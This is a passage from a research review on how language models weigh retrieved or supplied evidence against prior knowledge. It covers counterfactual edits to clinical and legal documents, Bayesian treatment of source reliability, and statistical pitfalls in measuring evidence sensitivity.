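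When given search results, search-trained models answered more factual questions correctly than conventional models that used the same amount of computation. With 400 million parameters, the search-trained model averaged 24.8% correct over eight sets of questions, against 7.5% for the conventional model. With 3.3 billion parameters, the figures were 32.0% and 23.9%. Both models in each pair received the same search results, so the gap reflects how well they used them.

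To test sensitivity, the researchers took 1,000 facts from the training documents and wrote passages that supported either the true value or a false one. One false passage gave Albert Einstein's birth year as 1889 instead of 1879. Both kinds of passage shifted the preferences of the search-trained models more than those of the conventional models. On the eight question sets, the search-trained models also followed altered passages more often.

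These models did worse without any evidence. This is partly by design, since the method teaches a model to look facts up instead of storing them. But the models also trained on less ordinary text, because the search results used up part of the computation. The 400-million-parameter model in the comparison above trained on 6.8 billion tokens of documents, while its conventional counterpart trained on 10.6 billion. The lower score without evidence therefore doesn't show that learning to use evidence erases prior knowledge.

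More dependence on the evidence did not always help. In one experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues replaced the search results used in training with summaries that always contained the fact needed next. The resulting model learned to depend on evidence of a quality that real searches seldom provide. It predicted new documents very well with such summaries and poorly without them. With real search results, it answered 9.7% of single-fact questions correctly, compared with 12.2% for the model trained on ordinary, messier results.

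The benefit was also smaller for larger models. After the researchers trained both kinds of model on further examples of searching, the conventional 3.3-billion-parameter model did better than the search-trained one when both used the same queries. All these models are far smaller than the leading models, so the results may not apply to leading models.

### Comparing models on cancer cases

The experiments so far follow individual models through training. A separate question is whether the more accurate of two finished models is usually less sensitive. Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, compared six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 224 cancer cases. Each model read a patient's records and recommended treatments.

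Turk scored the recommendations in two ways. The first score measures agreement with a panel of cancer specialists, mainly by how many of the treatments they favoured appear in the model's answer. The second, the Causal Sensitivity Score, measures whether the recommendations change correctly when the records do. Turk wrote twelve kinds of edit and specified the correct response to each before testing any model. They fall into five groups:

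- reversing the result of a tumour test
- adding a failed earlier treatment
- deleting the results of tumour tests
- adding or deleting a past operation
- changing the stage of the disease

For example, if an edit changes a tumour from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, the model should stop recommending trastuzumab, a drug that targets the HER2 protein. A judge model awards 1 point for a correct change, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none. The table shows both scores as percentages, with ranks in brackets. The last two columns show sensitivity scores for a sample of up to 100 edits to surgical history.

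| Model | Agreement with specialists | Sensitivity | Surgery edits, records in prompt | Surgery edits, records read with a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.0 (1) | 42.7 (4) | 6.5 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.5 (2) | 43.2 (3) | 11.5 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.5 (3) | 39.4 (5) | 7.0 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5 (4) | 30.9 (6) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 (5) | 43.9 (2) | 13.5 | 16.0 |
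| Grok 4.20 | 48.0 (6) | 47.3 (1) | 17.0 | 23.0 |

Grok 4.20 agreed least with the specialists and was the most sensitive. The agreement and sensitivity rankings have a rank correlation of −0.49 (*p* = 0.36), which is weak support for Turk's description of them as nearly opposite. Two unrelated rankings of six models would correlate at least this strongly, in either direction, 36% of the time, and Turk acknowledges that six models are too few for a reliable test. Every model changed rank, but this happens in 37% of random pairs of rankings.

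The negative correlation depends on the surgery edits. Without them, Turk's published scores give a rank correlation of about −0.03. The models did much better on some of the other edits, such as those where a treatment had failed, on which they scored 58–87%. Their overall scores on the 306 surgery edits ranged from 3.9% to 17.2%.

Turk calls the surgery results a universal safety blind spot, because the timing of treatment depends on whether a patient has had an operation. However, three medical professionals reviewed a sample of 49 scored surgery edits, and at least one of them judged 29 to be medically incoherent, such as an operation meant to cure a patient whose cancer had already spread. A model that kept its recommendation because the edit was incoherent would have scored zero. The average score on the other 20 edits was still only about 10%, so incoherence does not explain all the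 failures. Some records may also have contradicted the edits. If an edit deletes an operation but a later note still describes the patient as "post-op", it may be reasonable to infer that the operation took place.

Turk repeated the surgery test with models that had to request sections of the record through a tool instead of receiving the whole record. Five of the six models improved, by 2.5 to 20.3 points. GPT-5.4 requested much the same sections as the others but did not improve, which suggests that access to the information was not its main problem. The gains can't be credited to tool use alone, because the tool also divided the records into sections and cut off long ones, which may have hidden notes that contradicted the edits.

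### Accuracy and faithful reasoning

A larger comparison measured a related property, whether a model's answer follows from the reasoning it writes out. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested twelve open models on 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, law and computer code. They inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of each model's reasoning and let the model continue. They counted a model as faithful on a problem if its reasoning and answer agreed both with and without the insertion, and if the insertion changed its reasoning or answer. Departing from earlier reasoning did not count against a model if it explained why.

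By this measure, the models were faithful in about half of all cases. After adjusting for overall differences between models and between tasks, the researchers found a correlation of 0.09 between accuracy and faithfulness across combinations of model and task (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31, *p* ≈ 0.45). The data therefore rule out a strong correlation in either direction, but not a weak one.

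Han and colleagues edited the reasoning but not the evidence, so their result doesn't measure evidence sensitivity. A capable model might also often notice the inserted error and return to its original answer, and their definition counts this against the model because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed.

Their comparison of training stages is closer to the distillation results. For two families of small models, they tested versions trained on worked examples and versions trained further with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers. The further training lowered faithfulness from 60.1% to 46.3% in one family and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other.

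### Trade-off or independence

The comparisons between models give no good evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and sensitivity. Turk's negative correlation is well within the range of chance, and Han and colleagues' correlation is close to zero. Both results fit the simpler view that accuracy and sensitivity are separate properties and that neither predicts the other well. However, six models are too few to establish independence, and RFEval measured something other than evidence sensitivity.

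Training experiments give firmer evidence because they compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Distillation and COCONUT both raised accuracy but reduced sensitivity, so accuracy and sensitivity can conflict under a particular training method. But distillation raised both when the teacher had the decisive passage, so higher accuracy does not have to reduce sensitivity, even for the same student and questions. The conflict arises when training rewards answers a model can produce without reading the evidence closely. It weakens when the training signal depends on the decisive passage, or when the same question appears with documents that require different answers.

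## How far a model should follow its evidence

The tests so far count a model as successful when it changes its answer to match an edited document. That is fair if the document settles the question, but a search tool can also return a page that is outdated, mistaken or a joke. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) describes a case from May 2024 in which a search engine advised users to add glue to pizza sauce. The answer was faithful to its source, which was a joke in a forum thread.

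### Prior odds and reliability odds

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. From prior knowledge alone, a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. It then reads a document that supports B. Documents of this kind support the right answer with probability *r*, whichever answer that is. By Bayes' rule, the model's new odds should be

P(B | document) / P(A | document) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [r / (1 − r)].

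The first factor is the prior odds. The second is the document's reliability odds, because a document supporting B appears with probability *r* if B is right and 1 − *r* if A is right.

If such documents are right 60% of the time, the odds of B are (0.3/0.7) × (0.6/0.4) = 0.64, which is a probability of about 0.39, so the model should keep A. If they are right 90% of the time, the odds are (0.3/0.7) × (0.9/0.1) = 3.86, a probability of about 0.79, and the model should switch to B. The two answers are equally likely when *r* = 0.7, which is also the model's confidence in A. With two possible answers, then, the model should follow the document only if the document's reliability is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer.

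Now suppose a tester edits a document so that it supports B instead of A. With *r* = 0.6, the probability of A should fall from 0.78 to 0.61, so the answer should still be A. If the model's confidence is accurate, always answering A will be right on 70% of such questions, compared with 60% for always following the document. Always answering A is therefore the most accurate policy, but a tester who counts changed answers would find no sensitivity to evidence.

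The shift in log-odds would still show the document's influence. In Xu and colleagues' toy model, *p* (prior knowledge) is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 and *v* (the document) is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the log-odds should move by 2*v*, or 0.81. Such shifts can add up to a different answer as more evidence arrives. Three independent documents of the same kind that all support B would raise B's probability to 0.59, so the model should switch to B, but a model that ignored them would still answer A.

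With more than two answers, it also matters how a document goes wrong. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, derive a rule in which the reliability odds become

r / [(1 − r) · e],

where *e* is the probability that a wrong document would support B in particular, if A is right. With two answers, *e* is 1. Suppose instead that a contract could have any of ten notice periods. The model gives 30 days a probability of 0.7 and 60 days only 0.1, and the document gives 60 days. If wrong documents are equally likely to give any of the nine wrong periods, *e* is 1/9. Even with *r* = 0.6, the probability of 60 days rises to 0.60, and the model should switch. A mistaken document would seldom have landed on exactly that figure. But if mistaken pages usually repeat the same popular myth, *e* is close to 1 and a page that repeats the myth is weak evidence for it.

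### Evidence that settles the question by definition

In some tasks, such as checking a claim against a source, a model has to report whether the source supports the claim even if the source is wrong. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), for example, has a judge model decide whether the supplied context supports a legal answer, without drawing on outside legal knowledge. Similarly, a question about what one patient's scan shows has to be answered from that scan, because knowledge about other patients can't replace it. A radiologist may still consider how common a finding is when the image is blurred, but only to interpret the scan, not to overrule it.

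Developers can also treat a trusted collection of documents as authoritative. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system that answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. In one test, the model is given relevant passages, and its answer counts as unfaithful if it contradicts a passage, for instance on a dose, or adds a clinical claim that the passages don't support. Leaving something out or declining to answer doesn't count as unfaithful, because neither introduces a new and possibly dangerous claim.

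For such tasks the model should act as if *r* were 1, so its prior odds drop out of the calculation. For an open question, such as the highest safe dose of a drug, the document is one of several sources of evidence, including what the model learned in training. *Play Favorites* (2025) makes this distinction in its instructions to judge models, which require a summary to rest on its context but allow a model to use its own knowledge where the task doesn't require grounding.

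Benchmarks can score the same behaviour in opposite ways because they define the task differently. FaithEval tells the model to use only the passage, and counts the answer that wood is magnetic as a success when the passage says so. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) counts adopting a false answer from a passage as a failure, even when the prompt gives the passage priority over the model's knowledge.

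### Documents with wrong answers

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an early benchmark for open questions, took 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news and other facts, and altered the answer in each supporting document by varying amounts. It compared each model's answers with and without the document. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus did so in 31.3%. When only the document was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time.

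The models weighed the document against their own answer to some extent. They followed the document less often when they were more confident in their answer or when the altered value was further from that answer. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the original document gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document. It kept that answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but changed it to match the document when the value was the correct 30 mg or a false 45 mg, a moderate overdose.

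Wu and colleagues also tried a simple correction that keeps the model's own answer if its confidence in that answer ranks higher than its confidence in the answer it gives with the document. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on cases where at least one source was right, but it also raised the rate at which the model wrongly kept its own answer from 2.1% to 8.5%. The gain outweighed the loss on this benchmark, where Pham and Tran count 89% of the documents as altered. With mostly correct documents, the same correction could easily do more harm than good.

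### Trials of ladders and mustard gas

MedCounterFact goes further and makes the evidence absurd. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, began with 203 questions about whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another. Each question came with reports of the randomised trials that settle it. The researchers replaced the treatment throughout the question and the reports, leaving the results unchanged. They used four kinds of replacement:

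- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment, usually for some other condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card
- a poison or illicit drug, such as mustard gas or heroin, with "toxic dose" added where an overdose can kill

This produced 809 altered cases. Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". Without the trial reports, they were more often uncertain about the replacements than about the real treatments. With the reports, they mostly gave the same answers as for the real treatments, whether the replacement was a made-up word or a poison. Telling the models to be sceptical and to question the plausibility of the claims helped little. With those instructions, each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was still less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments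 than for the real ones. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 responded about as little to the change as the 8-billion-parameter version.

The models seldom included a warning in their written reasoning. One response suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Another started calculating how many patients in the "ladder arm" had begun HIV treatment. For poisons, up to 80% of responses with evidence showed no sign that anything was wrong.

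Mo and colleagues see a conflict between two things people want from a medical model. It should report trial evidence faithfully, but it should also question improbable evidence as a doctor would. For example, it should not endorse heroin just because a document reports good results. They explicitly avoid prescribing how models should treat every such case, but they object that current models appear to have no boundary between evidence to accept and evidence to challenge.

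How serious this failure is depends on the replacement. A made-up word could be the name of a new drug, so following the trials is reasonable. For a household object, the prior odds should outweigh the trials. Suppose a model gives one chance in 100,000 that a bowling ball works as a medicine, then reads a trial report saying it does, of a kind that is right 99% of the time. The probability rises only to about 0.1%, or about 9% after a second independent trial, so an error in the text is a much better explanation.

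The questions, however, ask what follows from the supplied studies. The answer "higher" can correctly describe the altered trials and still be terrible medical advice. A careful reader would report the result and add that the treatment must be a mistake. The answer labels leave no room for that warning, but the written explanations do, so the absence of warnings there is stronger evidence of a safety problem than the labels are.

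Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models. The first used another model to flag implausible evidence. The second had the model answer from prior knowledge, then showed it that answer beside the trials. Both remedies made the models somewhat more likely to notice a problem, but the models still tended to accept the evidence.

### Whether models can judge reliability

To weigh a document properly, a model needs sound estimates of its own confidence and of the document's reliability. Kawada and Kellis tested the first in nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters by showing them proposed answers to arithmetic problems and measuring how much of its original preference each model kept. A model that follows Bayes' rule gives its prior log-odds a weight of 1, but these models used weights between 0.20 and 0.65. In the two-answer example, a weight of 0.4 would raise B's probability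 to 0.52 after a document with *r* = 0.6, and the model would wrongly switch.

The same experiments show that no single level of trust suits every question, because a source that is equally reliable on all questions can help a model on hard ones and harm it on easy ones. On problems that the models almost never solved alone, a slightly wrong suggestion raised their rate of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems they could usually solve, such suggestions lowered the rate, in one case from 76.3% to 22.4%.

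*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give more weight to reliable sources. In nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, the newest being GPT-5, the researchers asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model that a named news outlet gave a different figure, and asked again. The size of the change in the model's answer correlated at only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true figures and resisting false ones, but no better at distinguishing reliable outlets from unreliable ones. The experiment assigned figures to outlets regardless of their reliability, so trusting the better outlets would not have made the answers more accurate. Outside the experiment, models should still trust reliable outlets more, and most of the 299 American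 users surveyed agreed.

The models had some information about how reliable the outlets were. When asked to rate an outlet before answering, they gave ratings that correlated at 0.41 with an established reliability score. Their changes then correlated at 0.46 with those ratings. Asking for the rating first therefore helps, though models still use it imperfectly.

Models distinguish broad types of source more readily. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and products. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference, even though copies of a claim, unlike independent reports, deserve no extra weight.

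### Strict adherence or calibrated trust

On one view, a model should always answer from the document it receives. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* takes this strictly: a model should decline if the document is insufficient, even when it knows the answer. Strict adherence makes errors easier to trace, because a reader can check the answer against the document and whoever maintains the document can correct it. The alternative is to let the model weigh the document against what it already knows, which requires judgement that models often lack. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt, although *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to following it.

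The opposing view is that users want the right answer, whatever the document says. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) calls this *situated faithfulness* and scores it as the average of a model's accuracy with correct documents and its accuracy with incorrect ones. A wrong document can't supply a missing answer, so a model that knows 60% of the answers can score at most 80%. The average also weights both kinds of document equally, as if half of all documents were wrong. That share is far too high for a hospital's own guidelines and may be too low for a forum.

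Pham and Tran prove that neither view can be best at every level of document reliability. In the two-answer example, always keeping A is right 70% of the time however reliable the documents are, while always following the document is right with probability *r*, so following the document is better only when *r* is above 0.7. They extend the proof to any fixed rule for combining the two sources. A rule that ignores how often documents are right does worse than one that accounts for it, except at the reliability levels where the fixed rule happens to be optimal.

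Pham and Tran tested this by asking the same questions with correct and incorrect facts from a knowledge graph. They scored each method by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, counting a refusal to answer as zero. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, methods that mainly followed the context scored between 64 and 72 on correct facts and between −57 and −74 on incorrect ones. The two methods that relied first on the model's memory largely avoided that loss but scored only 40 and 1 on correct facts. Pham and Tran's system, which was given the share of contexts that were correct, beat the best other method by 21 points when that share was half. Its advantage disappeared when nearly all the contexts were correct. On questions about housing law, which the model usually got wrong by itself, the system scored 2.0, while a method that simply read the documents scored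 11.4.

A developer seldom knows exactly what share of the documents is correct, but could estimate it by checking a sample. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies such estimates before the model receives any documents by multiplying each document's search score by a reliability value for its type of source. This helps only if the labels distinguish poor sources from good ones.

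Instructions also change how much a model relies on a document, sometimes in ways their author did not intend. Lai and Huang compared a prompt that let models resolve conflicts by their own judgement with one that told them to check the passage's reliability but then either answer from it or decline. On events from before the models' training cutoffs, the second prompt raised GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers from 42.7% to 74.8% and o4-mini's from 33.9% to 87.0%. It also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer. Warning models about misleading passages and telling them to prioritize their own knowledge restored at least 82.5% of the correct answers that each model had lost on false passages, and changed accuracy with true passages by less than one point. On events after its cutoff, GPT-5.1 adopted 92.0% of the false answers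 even under the first prompt, because it had little knowledge that could contradict them.

A model can also report both sources instead of choosing between the two views. Pham and Tran's system states what the context supports and what the model learned in training before it answers. For the altered olanzapine document, it could report that the document gives 45 mg and that this is higher than the model would predict without it. The first statement should change with every edit to the dose, while the second should depend on how reliable the document is.

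## How sensitivity measures can mislead

Sensitivity scores count a changed answer after an edit as use of the evidence, even when the change is unrelated to the edited fact. They also count an unchanged answer as neglect of the evidence, even when the model used the document and kept its answer because, for instance, the old fact still appears on another page.

### Answers that change anyway

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers. AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, measured this effect in a system that answers multiple-choice questions about long videos. The system searches a video for relevant frames, has a vision model describe them in words, and chooses an answer using the descriptions. Their test, called CARVE, keeps the frames that the system selected and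 repeats the later steps under two conditions:

- *Destroy*: the frames keep their number, order and timing, but a mathematical scrambling makes their content unrecognisable.
- *Sham*: the frames stay intact, and the system describes them and answers again.

The sham condition serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial. The score is the difference between two change rates:

Δ = (share of destroy runs that change the original answer) − (share of sham runs that change it).

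With three runs per condition on the benchmark LVBench, the answer changed in 63.9% of destroy runs and 34.6% of sham runs, so Δ averaged 29.3 percentage points. Without the sham condition, the reported effect would have been more than twice as large. When the researchers kept the descriptions fixed and repeated only the final step, 17.7% of answers changed, so much of the noise came from the vision model describing the same frames differently.

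The average was almost the same in three repetitions of the experiment, but scores for single questions were unreliable. If a question's true change rates are δ_d and δ_s, and each condition has *k* independent runs, the variance of its score is

[δ_d(1 − δ_d) + δ_s(1 − δ_s)] / *k*.

For a question with average rates, this gives a standard deviation of 0.39 with three runs per condition, which is larger than the average effect. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 46 runs per condition. A few runs can therefore show a tester how sensitive the system is overall, but not which of its answers depended on the video.

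AlHamidi and colleagues also used the score to decide which answers a second model should reconsider. They chose the 538 questions (out of 1,258) with a score of zero or less, where scrambling the frames had made no more difference than a rerun. The second model corrected 98 wrong answers and made 57 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 45.5% to 48.7%. The net gain was 7.6 answers per 100 reconsidered, compared with 5.1 to 5.3 for random selections of the same size, but this advantage could be due to chance. The scores were more precise with ten runs per condition, but the same rule then helped less, because many questions that had scored exactly zero now scored above zero and were no longer selected.

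AlHamidi and colleagues therefore separate sensitivity from *repairability*, which is whether a second look would correct the answer. An answer that doesn't depend on the frames may be right because the model used prior knowledge, and an answer that depends on them may be wrong because the system fetched the wrong part of the video. A developer can't tell from the sensitivity score alone which answers a second model would improve.

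A score that subtracts the rate of changed answers in the sham condition from the rate after scrambling can also rise because the sham rate falls. With ten runs per condition, correct answers had an average score of 0.43 when the system had found the part of the video that annotators marked as relevant, and 0.33 when it had not. About three quarters of that gap came from steadier answers in the sham condition, and the rest from more changes after scrambling. A reader needs both rates to tell these two causes apart.

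### Rewording as a control

Editing a fact always changes some of the wording too, whereas a rerun leaves the input unchanged. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Compared to What?* that a control should also change the wording. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 diagnosis questions from the medical exam benchmark MedQA for which gender should not matter. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after the swap, and 14.1% when they instead reworded one sentence of each question without changing its meaning. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27), so the 14.9%, on its own, is not good evidence of gender bias.

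The result was less clear for a 70-billion-parameter version. It changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording (*p* = 0.04). The larger model changed fewer answers overall, and gender may have had a small effect beyond that of the rewording.

The control paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit does. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens in descriptions of patients, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers to one question about treatment. When they reworded 60%, it changed 14%. An edit's effect would look too small next to a much heavier paraphrase and too large next to a much lighter one. Yang and colleagues therefore matched the share of tokens changed by the edit and the paraphrase.

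They used this control to recheck MedPerturb, a study that had found clinical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Of 120 comparisons (four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two models), only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, all of them for emotive language on the smaller model. Comparison with reruns alone would have been too lenient, because 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect by that standard, but 12 of those effects did not exceed the effect of rewording.

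This recheck used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed modest effects. The control can also be too strict, because a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning raises the noise floor.

Random changes in a model's answers are a particular problem when there are only two possible answers. Suppose a fact-checker ignores its evidence but changes 14% of its verdicts whenever the wording changes. If every edit reverses the correct verdict, the fact-checker will appear to follow 14% of the edits to cases it first got right. With open answers, such as sales figures, a random change would rarely produce the new correct figure.

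Measuring the direction of a shift can reveal effects that a count of changed answers nearly misses. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. However, changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average. Averaging can reveal a consistent bias because random wording effects, which raise the log-odds in some cases and lower them in others, tend to cancel out.

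### Faulty and unnatural edits

If an edit leaves the old fact elsewhere in the document, a model that uses the document can appear to ignore it. Suppose 10 of 100 edited contracts still give the old notice period in a schedule at the back. A model that relies on the schedule in those ten cases will have an answer retention of 10% even if it takes every answer from the contract. A partly updated document can also contradict itself, leaving no clearly right answer, as with the incoherent surgery edits in Turk's cancer records. Testers can prevent much of this by finding every mention of a fact before editing and checking that someone who sees only the edited version reaches the new answer.

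Leftover evidence is harder to find in images. AlHamidi and colleagues do not claim that scrambling the frames removes all usable information, so their score may understate how much the system depends on the video.

The opposite error occurs when an edit makes the input so strange that the model fails for that reason. Covering part of a photograph removes information, but it also adds a black rectangle that the model may never have seen in training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raises this problem for tests that delete the pixels an explanation ranks as important. If accuracy falls, either the lost information or the unfamiliar image could be the cause. The proposed remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), has three steps:

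1. Delete the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, in both training and test images.
2. Train a new model on the altered images, several times over to average out chance.
3. Compare its accuracy with that of a model trained on images with the same number of random pixels deleted.

The new model was trained on inputs with such deletions, so they are no longer unfamiliar. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes ROAR as one of the more defensible tests of explanations, but one that takes a lot of compute because every measurement requires a full retraining.

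Retraining also changes what the test measures. The new model may learn cues that the original never used, so its accuracy shows what information is left in the images, not what the original model relied on. Retraining doesn't solve the problem of leftover evidence either, because if two regions carry the same information, deleting one may not lower the new model's accuracy. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the results depend partly on the structure of the data, regardless of the model or the explanation, and warns against ranking explanations by ROAR scores alone.

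Someone testing a commercial language model can rarely retrain it, but they can make edits that look like ordinary input, as *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends. A fluent sentence with a different notice period looks more ordinary than a gap where the sentence was. If a tester has to delete something, an equally odd deletion elsewhere can show how much of the effect comes from the oddness, as in Lotfinia and colleagues' X-ray test.

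### Invented conflicts and real documents

Even a flawlessly edited passage may not resemble the documents a model receives in use. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) compares two popular sets of invented conflicts, CounterFact and ConflictQA, with text from real web searches. The evidence in CounterFact consists of bare statements such as "The capital of Japan is Stockholm", while ConflictQA has longer passages, many written by language models. The real text comes from the paper's new dataset, DRUID, which pairs 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites with passages found mostly through Google and Bing. About half of the passages from the search engines took no clear position on the claim or were not enough to settle it, and the invented sets leave out such passages.

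They measured how far each passage moved a model's probabilities for the labels "true", "false" and "none". Let P₀ be the probability of a label without the passage and P₁ the probability with it. The rescaled change is

(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − P₀) if the probability rises, and (P₁ − P₀) / P₀ if it falls.

The score is the average over the three labels, with the sign reversed for labels that the passage should make less likely. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the probability of "false" rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while "true" falls from 0.7 to 0.35 and "none" from 0.1 to 0.05. Each label contributes 0.5, so the score is 0.5. A negative score means the model moved away from what the passage supports.

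In the invented sets, the two models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, responded much more strongly to supporting passages than to refuting ones, and often moved away from the refuting ones. With the real passages, they responded less strongly to supporting passages and rarely moved away from refuting ones. A developer who tested only on the invented sets would have overestimated how strongly these models respond to support and how often they move away from refutation.

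In ConflictQA, which uses invented passages, Llama followed supporting passages more closely when they shared more words with the claim, but this overlap made little difference in DRUID, which uses real text.

Hagström and colleagues also describe conflicts between a passage and a model's prior knowledge as rare in real retrieved text, but their own figures don't support this. Llama's own answer conflicted with 97% of the supporting passages in CounterFact, 71% of the refuting passages in ConflictQA and 58% of the supporting passages in DRUID. DRUID's claims come from fact-checkers, who pick disputed ones, so conflicts may be less common in everyday questions. Both models are also small and old by current standards.

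Invented edits are still useful because the tester knows the right answer and can keep the rest of the document the same. The Wikipedia revisions that Schuster and colleagues collected offer some of this control with more natural text, since people wrote both versions for real readers and the two differ in a known fact.

### Judges that reject everything

A model can also score well on a sensitivity test by always giving the answer that the edits make correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, found a clear case among vision-language models, which process both images and text. The models had to judge from pictures whether an agent in a simple grid world had completed its task, such as fetching a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. For each successful run, the researchers made a failed one by changing the starting conditions, for instance by moving the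 goal, and repeating the same actions. These are the results for two models on 442 such pairs:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the successful run | 4.3% | 52.3% |
| Rejects the failed run | 99.3% | 62.9% |
| Rejects the failed run, if it accepted the successful one | 100% | 60.2% |
| Right on both runs | 4.3% | 31.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected almost every run, so a tester who looked only at the failed runs would wrongly conclude that it was much more sensitive to failure. The third row is just as misleading, though it looks fairer, because Claude's perfect score covers only the 19 pairs whose successful run it accepted. GPT-5.4 scores much higher on pair accuracy, shown in the last row. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore flag any judge that accepts fewer than 10% of successful runs, and treat the conditional rate as unstable when it is based on fewer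 than ten pairs.

This kind of habit can depend on the prompt. In a related test with 98 pairs and an example of a successful run, Claude accepted 25.5% of successful runs when asked for a direct answer and 69.4% when asked for a structured verdict. Its pair accuracy rose from 22.4% to 54.1%.

A model that uses its evidence can still have low pair accuracy if it fails to detect what changed. When GPT-5.4 received selected facts about each run as text instead of pictures, its pair accuracy rose from 46.9% to 76.5%. Misread pictures probably explain many of its failures, although the gain varied considerably between types of task.

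Developers can also exploit a pattern in the edits, deliberately or by accident. Suppose "yes" is correct for 80% of the training questions, and the test designers make "no" correct for 80% of the test questions to penalise guessing. A system that always gives the rarer training answer will score 80% without looking at the evidence. A test is harder to exploit if it mixes edits that require different answers and includes ordinary items, and if developers tune their systems on data without the same pattern.

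A method that trains a model to attend to the right evidence also needs a control that runs the same training with the wrong evidence, as Huynh and colleagues did with their scrambled list of facial movements. If accuracy is just as high with the wrong evidence, then accuracy can't show that the model uses the right evidence.

### Retention compares different questions

Answer retention has the same weakness as the conditional rate for the judges, because each model's rate is calculated on its own set of questions. In an invented example, two models read 100 contracts, half of them plain and half convoluted. Whenever a model abandons a previously correct answer after an edit, it gives the new correct answer.

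| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain contracts: right on the original | 50 | 50 |
| Plain contracts: keeps the old answer after the edit | 5 | 5 |
| Convoluted contracts: right on the original | 0 | 30 |
| Convoluted contracts: keeps the old answer after the edit | 0 | 15 |
| **Answer retention** | 5/50 = 10% | 20/80 = 25% |
| **Pair accuracy** | 45/100 = 45% | 60/100 = 60% |

Model B behaves exactly like Model A on the plain contracts and does better on the convoluted ones, where it follows 15 edits and Model A follows none. Yet Model B's retention is two and a half times Model A's, which makes Model B look less sensitive. The convoluted contracts don't raise Model A's retention because it got all the originals wrong.

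On the 50 contracts that both models first answered correctly, retention is 10% for each. Comparing models only on questions they all first answered correctly removes the distortion, but this set shrinks as you add models and contains mostly easy questions. Pair accuracy avoids the problem because it counts every pair for every model.

The same problem arises when testers compare a model before and after training. Xu and colleagues' distilled student model answered more of the original questions correctly after training, so its retention rates before and after cover different sets of questions. Their finding still holds, because the kept answers also nearly doubled as a share of all questions.

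Some retention is also due to chance. A model that guesses at random between two labels will, on average, repeat half of its correct guesses after an edit, so its retention will be about 50% even though it used neither prior knowledge nor the document.

### Errors in grading

A program or another language model usually decides whether an answer has changed, and its mistakes can look like changes. Suppose a grader sorts answers into two categories and misjudges 5% of them at random. If a model's real answer stays the same after an edit, the grader will still report a change whenever it misjudges exactly one of the two answers, which happens in

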